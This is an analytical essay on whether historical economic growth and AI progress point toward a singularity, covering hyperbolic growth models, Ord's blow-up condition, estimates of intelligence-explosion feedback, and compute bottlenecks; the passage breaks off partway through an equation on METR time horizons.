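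The comparison favors Hanson less than it seems. Four exponentials have eight adjustable constants, several more than a hyperbola, so they should fit better. The ancient output figures are also largely derived from population figures. As Hanson (2000) explains, the economic historian Brad De Long found that the growth rate of world population rose and fell with output per person between about 1850 and 1950. De Long used that relation to estimate earlier incomes. Roodman doubts that a relation from that period holds for the Stone Age.

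Hanson checked the models on later data. Fitted only to figures up to 1900, the four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the 20th century, and it grew 37-fold. The three-mode version predicted 22-fold growth. It has also done poorly since, because its doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of more than 11 percent a year. The model allows the world economy to approach that rate gradually over a long period, but the economy has shown little sign of doing so.

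None of Hanson's growth modes reaches infinity at a finite date, as the hyperbola does, but output would still double every couple of weeks if a fourth mode were as much faster than industry as industry was than farming. In a later version, Hanson expected a doubling time "measured in days, not years", and thought the new mode might appear within a century. He called the evidence weak, and it comes from only two or three earlier transitions. In the 1998 paper, his estimates for the date of the next transition ranged from 1963 to 2162, depending on the version of the model and which earlier mode he used as a guide.

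An endless sequence of such modes would produce a pole again. If each mode lasted for the same number of doublings and was 100 times faster than the last, a mode lasting 100 years would be followed by one lasting a year, then one lasting less than four days. Infinitely many modes would fit into just over 101 years. Hanson considers an endless sequence unreasonable. He leaves open how many more modes are possible, but thinks growth this fast would very likely reach physical limits within a few decades.

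### What would distinguish a hyperbola from a few jumps

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel reviewed the evidence for Kremer's hypothesis and found very little. He accepts that growth sped up greatly around the industrial revolution. The dispute is over whether this speedup continued a trend that had been under way for thousands of years or was a single transition.

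The two hypotheses differ most in the long farming era, between the beginnings of agriculture and about 1500. On a hyperbola, growth should have kept accelerating throughout as population rose. With a few jumps, it should have varied around a roughly constant rate. Kremer reprinted several sets of population estimates, and two of them give these average growth rates:

| Period | McEvedy and Jones (1978) | Deevey (1960) |
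|---|---|---|
| Early farming to 4000 BC | 0.009% | 0.070% |
| 4000 BC to AD 1 | 0.080% | 0.011% |
| AD 1 to 1650 | 0.071% | 0.086% |
| 1650 to 1900 | 0.44% | 0.43% |

(The first period starts in 10,000 BC for McEvedy and Jones and in 8000 BC for Deevey.)

In McEvedy and Jones's estimates, which both Kremer and Roodman rely on, population grew slightly more slowly after the year 1 than in the 4,000 years before. Average population was about six times larger in the later period, so Kremer's equation predicts growth six times faster, and Roodman's exponent predicts growth nearly three times faster. In Deevey's estimates, growth slowed sharply after 4000 BC, then sped up about eightfold after the year 1. The two sets of estimates differ because McEvedy and Jones put world population in 4000 BC at 7 million, while Deevey put it at 86.5 million.

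Roodman writes that published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but here they differ by a factor of 12, at a date that matters a great deal to the argument. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman tested the effect of errors in the early figures by raising or lowering all of them together, with the largest changes to the oldest, and the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. But errors in the same direction leave the shape of the curve much the same, while an error at one date can create or remove an acceleration.

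Four kinds of evidence would help to settle the question:

- Independent population estimates for several dates within the farming era, good enough to show whether growth became several times faster or stayed about the same. The figure for the year 1 is especially important, and the estimates Kremer reprinted range from 133 million to 300 million.
- Separate records for regions that had little contact. If growth jumped in each region soon after farming arrived there, and was otherwise steady, that would favor jumps.
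- Growth rates before farming. A hyperbola requires slow but positive growth among hunters and gatherers, so a flat population would count against it.
- Better figures for the centuries from 1200 to 1800, to show whether growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution.

Archaeologists have some evidence of the second kind. They count radiocarbon-dated remains from each period and treat the number as a rough measure of population. Garfinkel reports that several of these records show isolated surges, which the archaeologists connect with intensive agriculture. But people who settle down also leave different remains, so the count may change even when the population does not. Garfinkel gives a one-in-three chance that the records are useless for this question. He also acknowledges that researchers might be using the surge to date the start of intensive agriculture, which is supposed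 to explain the surge.

### The defenders reply

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel in the comments. He agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration, but pointed out that they were also among the main evidence against acceleration, since growth in those centuries was lower than a hyperbola predicts. Without them, the remaining evidence is the long-run speedup, which everybody accepts, and the figures after 1500, which show growth rising over several centuries. He thought three exponentials fit the post-1500 figures terribly, and that a theory with more constants should have to fit better to be equally believable.

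Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials. The period was also unusual because potatoes and maize from the Americas let the Old World support many more people. He found jumps plausible mainly because foraging, farming and industrial societies seem to grow in different ways. Foragers who moved around couldn't accumulate much capital, for example, and farming societies relied on plants and animals for nearly all their energy. He listed seven such differences between farming and industry. Christiano thought the length of the list weakened Garfinkel's case, since seven separate causes would normally change at different times and produce a smooth curve. Garfinkel answered that they did change within the same few centuries, whether or not anyone knows why.

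Roodman objected that Garfinkel's review, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), tested the wrong thing. Garfinkel had mostly asked whether the growth rate was proportional to size, which means B = 1, but any B above zero leads to a pole. Garfinkel's fit to population before 1700 put B between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range excludes Kremer's value and includes exponential growth (B = 0), but it also includes many curves with poles. So even taken at face value, the data from before 1700 cannot show whether there is a pole.

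Roodman also objected that a claim about fit means little without a model of the errors, because every curve fits if a theory allows errors of any size and pattern. He was still open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that those episodes are all over. His own results point that way, with a run of high figures in the 19th century and low ones since.

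The two sides ended up closer than they began. Christiano said that, judging from history alone, his answer on another acceleration was only "maybe, maybe not", and he expected to learn more from watching the technology. Holden Karnofsky, who has used the accelerating pattern to argue that this century could be the most important in history, called that pattern a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit in *A note on historical economic growth*. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) argues that growth theory and the demographic transition together explain both the long acceleration and the past 150 years of steady growth in the richest countries. On this account, extending the old curve is not enough, because it would resume only if something replaced the broken link between higher output and more people.

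Newer work on productivity gives some support to jumps. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, studied total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. He found that it grows by a constant amount, rather than by a constant percentage as economists usually assume, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found the same pattern of constant amounts across countries and periods, and found that professional forecasts fit it better than the exponential one. Between the increases, growth is linear and has no pole. These findings concern productivity, and total output also depends on the amount of labor and capital, so they do not directly refute Roodman's equation. But technology is the part of the economy that is supposed to drive the acceleration.

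A jump in growth could still come. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson expects one within a century or so, after which the economy would double every month or faster. He admits that the data on the early eras are "pretty poor", so the clearest test of his theory is whether this jump happens.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize, asked what economic statistics would already show if computers were about to make growth explode. He avoided the ancient figures in this work, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper published in revised form in 2021.

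Whether growth speeds up depends on how easily information technology can replace other things. Suppose computing becomes cheaper every year while haircuts do not. If people respond by spending a growing share of their income on computing, the economy gradually comes to consist of its fastest-improving part, and overall growth speeds up. If they still want haircuts, most of their money ends up going to what improves slowly, which holds back growth. The same applies to production. If machines can easily replace workers, capital can build more capital with less and less labor, which is in limited supply. If production requires both machines and workers, the shortage of workers limits growth.

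Nordhaus derived several signs from this and checked them, mainly against American data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Spending shifts toward the goods whose prices fall fastest | No general shift |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
| Wage growth speeds up | No |
| Capital receives a growing share of income | Yes, slowly |
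| Information technology makes up a growing share of capital | Yes, slowly |

In the model behind Nordhaus's wage test, wages soar even as machines replace workers and labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. This happens because each remaining worker has an enormous amount of capital to work with. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Even the two signs he found were changing so slowly that they pointed to a date about a century away or later.

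These tests suit the question better than another fitted curve because each one checks a step in a proposed mechanism. Their results also count against any hyperbola with a pole in the 2040s, which would have made growth unusually fast by the 2010s. They are much weaker evidence about a mechanism that has only just started. Nordhaus's data end before companies began selling large language models widely, and an industry that doubles every year can still be too small to affect national statistics. If it makes up 0.1 percent of the economy, it will take almost seven years to reach 10 percent. Researchers need to repeat the tests on new data, starting with the shares of income and capital, which can change before overall growth does.

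### Milestones that come closer together

Ray Kurzweil's best-known argument for acceleration uses a list of events instead of economic data. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, with the time since each one on the horizontal axis and the time until the next on the vertical axis. On logarithmic scales, the points fell close to a straight line, with gaps that shrank from hundreds of millions of years between the earliest milestones to a few years between the latest.

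Roodman mentions an earlier list of this kind by François Meyer, who in 1947 picked out four upswings in human development, in 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. The gaps are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each roughly 0.4 times the one before. If that pattern continued, infinitely many upswings would occur by about 2180.

The main objection is that people remember recent events in finer detail. A history of technology might list the telephone, radio, television and the internet as separate milestones, but cover tens of thousands of years of toolmaking with a single entry. The milestones would then get closer together toward the present even if the pace of change had not increased.

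Suppose exactly one important event happens every year, forever, so there is no acceleration. Someone then compiles a list and includes an event from x years ago with probability 10/x. An event from 10 years ago is certain to be included, one from 100 years ago has a one-in-ten chance, and one from 1,000 years ago has a one-in-a-hundred chance.

| Years before the list | Events that happened | Events expected on the list | Average gap on the list |
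|---|---|---|---|
| 10–100 | 90 | 23 | 3.9 years |
| 100–1,000 | 900 | 23 | 39 years |
| 1,000–10,000 | 9,000 | 23 | 390 years |

The gaps shrink tenfold from each row to the one above it. On Kurzweil's axes, the listed events would scatter around a straight line like the one he found, although the true gap between events was always one year. The number 23 is 10 × ln 10, and it is the same in each row because the chance of being remembered falls exactly as fast as the period lengthens.

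Kurzweil said in his defense that he had not chosen the events to suit the argument. He plotted together 15 lists from sources including the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists differed in detail but followed the same trend. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had collected most of them for a 2002 paper, in which he used 13 sets of milestones and grouped events that appeared in several sets.

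Combining many lists corrects well for one author's tastes, but not for a bias that all the authors share, and all of them were looking back from roughly the same date. In the example above, 15 people who independently followed the 10/x rule would choose different events but get the same false trend, and averaging their lists would only make the line smoother. Reference works are also not entirely independent, since their authors read each other's work.

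Modis treated each milestone as a jump in complexity and fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the jumps. He found no singularity and preferred the logistic curve, on which change had already reached its fastest rate and would slow down from then on. Kurzweil used largely the same lists but expected change to keep accelerating.

The selection objection means that the spacing of milestones can't be used to measure how fast change has accelerated, or to date a pole. It does not show that the acceleration is an illusion. Stone tools changed very little for hundreds of thousands of years, and forgetting can't plausibly explain why we know of no invention like the steam engine from that time. Population estimates are poor, but they also leave no doubt that growth is much faster now than in the Stone Age.

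Lists from different periods could help distinguish real acceleration from selective memory. If the acceleration is real and hyperbolic, lists compiled in 1750, 1850 and 1950 should all converge on about the same pole date, whereas if it comes from selection, each should converge on the time when its author was writing. Meyer's list converges on a date more than two centuries after it was compiled, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the selection objection, but four dates are too few to be strong evidence. A proper comparison would need long lists by earlier authors, chosen before anyone had calculated where they converge.

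## When a feedback process can reach infinity in finite time

Kremer's loop of people and ideas and Hanson's growth modes both describe growth that became much faster, but only Kremer's loop reaches infinity in finite time. Whether growth leads to such a singularity depends on how strongly a quantity speeds up its own growth and how long each round of feedback takes, so a forecaster who knows the mechanism behind the growth can work it out.

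Most models of such feedback start from the equation

dA/dt = kA^r.

A is the quantity, dA/dt is how fast it increases, and the constant k scales that rate. The exponent r measures the strength of the feedback, because doubling A multiplies the rate of increase by 2^r. The table shows what happens when A starts at 1 and k is 1, with time in years.

| r | A after t years | Value after 9 years | Infinite after |
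|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | √(1 + 2t) | 4.4 | never |
| 0 | 1 + t | 10 | never |
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 30 | never |
| 1 | e^t | 8,103 | never |
| 1.1 | 1/(1 − t/10)^10 | 10 billion | 10 years |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | past the pole | 1 year |

Below r = 1, growth is slower than exponential. At r = 1 it is exponential. Above r = 1 there is always a pole, since A^(1 − r) then falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, as N^(−1/k) did in the 1960 population equation. If A starts at A₀, the pole comes after

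1/((r − 1)·k·A₀^(r − 1))

years. Even r = 1.01 gives a pole, though with the table's starting values it is a century away. In this notation, the 1960 equation had r at about 2.01, and Roodman's best estimate for world output was 1.55 before allowing for random shocks.

With this equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date, because the equation uses a power of A. Other formulas can produce faster-than-exponential growth that remains finite at every date.

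### The blow-up condition

The philosopher Toby Ord examined the general case in a paper published by the research organization Forethought. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, replaces kA^r with any function f(A). If A is increasing at the rate f(A), a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up these times from the starting value to infinity gives the date of the pole:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

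If this integral is finite, there is a pole. If it is infinite, A never gets to infinity. Ord calls this the *blow-up condition*. (The function f must also stay positive, or growth will stop on the way.)

For f(A) = A², starting from 1, the integral is exactly 1, so A is infinite after one year. For f(A) = A, the integral up to a level A is log A, which has no limit, so there is no pole. (All logarithms here are natural.)

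The function A log A lies between these two. Its growth rate, f(A)/A, is log A, which keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which rises without limit, though very slowly, so A is finite at every date. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), an exponential of an exponential. The next table gives the years needed to reach various levels from A = 2.

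| Level | dA/dt = A | dA/dt = A log A | dA/dt = A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13.1 | 3.0 | just under 0.5 |
| 10^100 | 230 | 5.8 | just under 0.5 |
| 10^1,000,000 | 2.3 million | 15.0 | just under 0.5 |
| infinity | never | never | 0.5 |

Ord suggests that A log A might describe a population of AI researchers in which each researcher's productivity rises slightly as the population grows, in proportion to the logarithm of its size. He admits that this growth would only narrowly avoid a pole, and that duplicated work or harder problems could easily bring it back below A log A.

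A very small change in the growth formula can create a pole. If dA/dt is A(log A)^1.01 instead of A log A, A reaches infinity about 100 years after A = 2. The two formulas differ by less than 3 percent at every level from 2 to a million, which is far too little to detect in data on technology.

A pole also doesn't guarantee much growth beforehand. If dA/dt = e^A and A starts at zero, A is infinite after one year, but it is still below 14 half a minute before then.

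### Feedback that works in rounds

In a differential equation, every gain immediately starts producing further gains, but real feedback takes time. A child has to grow up before having children, and an AI company has to train a new model before it can use it to work on the next one. Ord calls the time for one full feedback cycle the *generation time*.

Suppose A starts at 1 and increases by A² once a year instead of continuously. Its first six values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and after ten years it is a 209-digit number. The continuous version becomes infinite after one year, when the yearly version has only reached 2. A also stays finite with shorter steps. With ten steps a year, each adding a tenth of A², the value after one year is 6.1. As long as the steps have a fixed length, only finitely many fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount.

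Ord then lets the length of the rounds vary. If the nth round takes Tₙ years and adds ΔAₙ, there is a singularity if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The sum of all the times, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, is finite.
- The sum of all the gains, ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + …, is infinite.

If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds are complete by any given date, so A is still finite. If the gains have a finite sum, A stays below a ceiling however many rounds there are. If the times have a finite sum and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period and carry A past every finite level.

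Neither condition can compensate for the other. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the rounds keep getting shorter, but their total time has no limit, and a million of them take 14.4 years. There is then no pole, even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, infinitely many rounds fit into about 101 years, so there is a pole, although the first million rounds add only 14.4 to A.

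The result implies that a forecaster should measure the generation time rather than the doubling time. In the yearly example, A doubles almost eleven times during the fifth year, or about once every 34 days, and the doubling time keeps shrinking toward zero. But each generation still takes a year, so there is no pole. Critics of the 1960 population forecast relied on a similar limit when they objected that pregnancy takes nine months.

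A smooth equation is still a good approximation for many purposes. Ord's example is a microphone picking up its own sound from a speaker 30 meters away. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which listeners often don't notice. The steps matter once A changes a great deal within a single round. This must eventually happen on a hyperbola, because the doubling time shrinks below any fixed generation time before the pole. The smooth equation is therefore least reliable in the part of the curve that leads to infinity.

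Generation times in AI vary widely. According to Ord, designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its *scaffold*, the software that connects the model to its tools, in seconds. But Ord expects the gains from faster scaffolds to run out quickly if the model stays the same. He thinks each of these loops can become much shorter, but not arbitrarily short.

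### Solomonoff's artificial computer scientists

Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, described a loop with a shrinking generation time in 1985. Ord gives a simplified version. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and then start doing the research that makes them faster. After the first doubling, these digital researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is

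2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Both conditions are satisfied, because the times have a finite sum and speed doubles infinitely often.

The original argument has more moving parts. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years. When artificial researchers equaled the human computer science community, he reasoned, there would be twice as much research and the halving would take two years. He wrote c for the size of the whole community, human and artificial, measured in units of the human one, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys:

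dc/dt = Rx, and d(ln x)/dt = (ln 2/4)·c.

The first equation means that spending on computers adds researchers. The second means that more researchers make computing cheaper. R is the yearly spending, with R = 1 meaning enough to buy the equivalent of the human community in one year at the starting price. Together the equations make the growth of c depend on c², so there is a pole for any positive spending. Solomonoff calculated that c would be infinite after 4.62 years if R = 1, after 11.11 years if R = 0.1, and after 21.51 years if R = 0.01. (Solving his equations exactly gives about a tenth of a year less each time.)

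Solomonoff did not believe that growth would actually become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and that continued cost reductions depended on technologies nobody had discovered. But he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years before his middle case reaches infinity.

That claim depends on the equations holding almost until the pole. In the middle case, c reaches 100 only about six weeks before the pole. By then the cost of computing would be halving every two weeks, so engineers would have to design, build and start using a new generation of chips within days. Solomonoff assumed that research labor was the only limit on progress in computing, but building factories and making chips would take time even with unlimited labor.

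### AI systems that do AI research

Recent models mostly avoid this problem by holding the stock of chips fixed and modeling whether AI systems could keep accelerating AI progress through better software alone. New software can go into use much faster than new factories.

These models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1 − β).

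- A is the level of technology. In the AI version it is usually software efficiency, meaning how much work a given amount of computing power can do.
- L is the number of researchers.
- δ is a constant for research productivity.
- λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, some of them duplicate each other's work.
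- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The larger it is, the more each advance slows the next.

With a fixed number of human researchers and β above zero, growth is slower than exponential. The AI version assumes that AI systems can do all the research. If C is the computing power available, the number of AI researchers it can run is proportional to C·A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many copies on the same chips. Replacing L with C·A gives

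dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1 + λ − β).

This is the equation dA/dt = kA^r again, with r = 1 + λ − β. The solution has a pole if λ is greater than β, that is, when the extra researchers from each improvement more than make up for the greater difficulty of the next one. As Ord notes, this is a model of an explosion in AI labor. The AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent.

### Estimates close to the threshold

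Many papers instead report the ratio λ/β, which they also call r. The threshold is still 1, since λ/β is above 1 exactly when 1 + λ − β is. The ratio is easier to estimate because, if progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), by researchers at the institute Epoch AI, estimates it using the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a newer estimate and compares it with earlier ones, including one for computer chess by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho. The table's first two rows come from Ho and Whitfill, and its last comes from Tadepalli.

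| Software | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI models, mainly the computing needed to run them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

(The first two ranges are 90 percent intervals and the others 95 percent.)

Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 is only slightly above the threshold of 1. It is the ratio of the logarithms of two annual growth factors, about 2.5 for software efficiency and about 2.4 for research staff at leading companies. If staff had grown 2.6-fold instead, the ratio would have been below 1 and the model would have had no pole.

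Tadepalli also drops the assumption that AI can do all the research. In his model, efficiency and capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit progress, while improving only capability spreads the same computing power over more tasks. His central estimate for the capability condition is 3.45, above the threshold of 1, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the simulations only cover the range of published evidence.

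The estimates for language models may be less reliable than they look. Ho and Whitfill point out that counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that many language models use. They also lacked detailed figures over time for software quality, so they assumed software quality improved at a constant rate.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how fast an explosion could be. Averaged over three fields of AI, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. The paper assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, so progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. On the same figures, the pole comes only two months later.

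A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, although Jones's model normally limits λ to at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. Setting λ to 1 while keeping the ratio the same would lower r to 1.28 and delay the tenfold speed-up to about 23 months. The speed of the forecast explosion therefore depends on λ as well as the ratio.

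Generation time is a more serious problem for the last part of that forecast. When progress is ten times faster, software quality doubles every two weeks, but Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. They suggest that companies might keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and that more efficient training would take less time. They acknowledge that nobody knows how far either approach can go.

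In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured AI ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By their rough calculation, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for the loop to sustain itself, and the actual gain has been about 9 percent. The loop therefore has about 60 percent of the strength it needs, though they find it has been getting stronger. This is compatible with the higher estimates in the table because most of those concern a future in which AI does all the research.

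### The dispute over computing power

AI researchers need both ideas and the computing power to test them. If the number of researchers soars while the number of chips stays the same, researchers may have to wait to run their experiments.

A simple and plausible way to allow for this is to write research effort as K^ε·L^(1 − ε), where K is the computing power for experiments, L is the number of researchers, and ε is computing power's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about two-thirds. If K is fixed, doubling the number of researchers then raises research effort by only 26 percent. Multiplying the ratio λ/β by one-third to account for this removes the pole, because it brings all their estimates below 1, including the one for language models, which falls to 0.63.

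But the formula is uncertain. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing power, for example by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power eventually limits research effort, however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an elasticity below 1 rules out an explosion unless ideas become easier to find as technology improves, which they consider implausible.

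They tried to estimate the elasticity from the spending choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, so changes in the companies' spending should show how well one can replace the other. If research depends on total computing power, the estimated elasticity is 2.58 and an explosion is possible. If it depends on the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, the estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

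Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and no direct figures for research computing. They assumed it was always one-third of the computing power used for training. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The data can't settle the dispute, which depends on whether researchers can learn what works in large models by testing small ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale.

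Even if computing power rules out a pole, AI progress could become very fast. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through one common formula in which researchers and computing power can replace each other fairly easily, but not quite easily enough for an explosion. With an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers, software progress would be at most about 30 times faster, and at that speed a decade of progress would take four months.

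### What a finite record can show

Even if researchers solved all these measurement problems and found that r had been 1.4 for ten years, they couldn't conclude that the process has a pole. The blow-up condition depends on f(A) all the way to infinity, and they would have measured f(A) only up to the present level of A.

A process that follows dA/dt = A² up to A = 1,000 and dA/dt = 1,000A after that grows hyperbolically at first and then exponentially, so it never reaches infinity in finite time. Conversely, a process that starts at 1 and follows dA/dt = A up to 1,000 and dA/dt = A²/1,000 after that looks exactly exponential for almost seven years, then becomes infinite within one more. This is Goodman's grue problem again, applied to the mechanism instead of the curve.

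Ord concludes that growth measured over a finite stretch can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the form of f. In his example, a measure of AI grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continues, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than exponential but has no pole. The discrete version has the same problem, because a record of ever shorter rounds doesn't show whether later rounds will keep getting shorter.

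Ord still regards an r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and an r below 1 as some evidence against it. He also suggests tracking how r changes and how far the generation time can fall, and having AI companies report their generation times. Unlike a longer record, a mechanism may give a reason to expect r to rise or fall at levels nobody has reached.

Cunningham and colleagues give two such reasons for r to fall. First, a component may be close to its limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast. Second, AI may speed up only part of the work. Suppose training requires two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, but it can't fall much further, however good AI becomes at that process. They expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which the loop sustains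 itself for a while and then slows down.

### The modelers' reply

Most people who use these equations accept that A will not become infinite. According to Ord, they claim only that a hyperbola may describe growth better than an exponential over some substantial range. If the limit on A is many orders of magnitude above its present level, the hyperbola may be accurate for a short time but over an enormous range of abilities.

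This is a good reply, and it makes the forecasts easier to judge. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, progress becomes ten times faster once software is about 360 times better than at the start. The forecast therefore requires r to stay near 1.39 only over that range. Gains of that size have some historical precedent. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. But computing power and research staff also grew rapidly over those years, while the forecast keeps computing power fixed.

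But as with the razor and sprint curves, the curve's usefulness over a limited range does not support the date at which it goes to infinity. Used this way, the forecast is only a claim that growth will be faster than exponential between two stated levels.

The equations are also open to doubt well before the pole. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones designed his model for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. The model has no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

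Ord sketches a more plausible course in which AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. A hyperbola could fit this second stage well. When the generation time can fall no further, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before, and it eventually levels off. Ord stresses that this course could still be dangerous, since AI that made research ten times faster would compress a decade of progress into a year.

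### Does a fifth blade speed the invention of a sixth?

Nobody applied this kind of test to razors in 2006, but it can be done without data. The number of blades could follow dN/dt = kN^r with r above 1 only if razors with more blades helped companies add further blades faster. A five-blade razor doesn't design razors or increase the number of engineers who do. AI systems, by contrast, write most of the code at some of the companies that build them. That alone doesn't put r above 1, but it gives AI a feedback loop that razors lack.

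Razors do have two weaker feedback loops. If an extra blade increases sales, the company has more money for research. And when one company adds a blade, its rival has a reason to add another, as Gillette did after the Quattro. Rivalry can keep the count rising, but a company has no obvious way to respond to a ten-blade razor faster than to a five-blade one. If each response takes about the same time and adds one blade, r is zero and growth is linear. Fitting more blades into the same space also becomes harder, which would slow growth further.

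The discrete-step theorem leads to the same conclusion. Adding one blade per round satisfies the condition on gains, since infinitely many single blades make an infinite total, so the singularity depends entirely on the time between launches. On the razor curve with its pole in 2018, 60/(2018 − t), the wait is two years for a sixth blade, seven weeks for a 21st and two days for a 101st. A company would have to design each razor, test it, retool its factory and get the product into shops in that time, and having 100 blades on the previous model would not help with any of this.

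## Curves fitted to AI progress

In February 2026 Cam Pedersen published *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-satirical essay with a countdown accurate to the millisecond. Pedersen took five measures of AI progress and fitted each one with a hyperbola plus a constant:

y = k/(t₀ − t) + c.

The measures were scores on MMLU (a broad exam for language models), the amount of AI output a dollar buys, the time between major releases, the share of code that AI writes, and the yearly number of research papers on "emergent" behavior (abilities that appear in a model unexpectedly). For each measure, Pedersen tried many pole dates to find the closest fit. Only the paper count had a best date before the end of the search range, a Tuesday in 2034. For the other four, a later pole always fit at least as well as an earlier one, so the best date was the last one in the range.

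This happens because a hyperbola far from its pole is almost a straight line. When the pole is T years away, the slope grows by a fraction 2/T a year, which is 20 percent at ten years and 0.2 percent at a thousand. A larger k keeps the curve equally steep as the pole moves later. So if the data lie on a line or bend downward, moving the pole later always improves the fit.

Some of the measures had little chance of producing a pole. An exam score cannot pass 100 percent, and the share of AI-written code had only two data points, which a hyperbola with any pole date can fit exactly. Pedersen also took the logarithm of output per dollar, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. The essay concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people get excited about them at an accelerating rate, but for output per dollar, whose raw figures span five orders of magnitude, the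 constant rate comes from the logarithm.

The pole for the papers is weak evidence too, because the method would also find a pole in exponential growth. Suppose a quantity doubles every five years and the data cover ten years. The best-fitting hyperbola of Pedersen's form then reaches infinity about 15 years after the midpoint of the data, although the quantity never does. A best-fitting pole date shows only that a series bends upward, as many series do.

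Pedersen took the date as the point by which the trend must break, not as a forecast of infinitely many papers. When a reader found that three of the MMLU scores were wrong, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date, to the millisecond.

### Hyperbolas for time horizons

A more serious attempt used data from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. The time horizon measures difficulty, since the model often finishes several times faster than a person.

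For each model METR fits a curve of the form

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log₂L,

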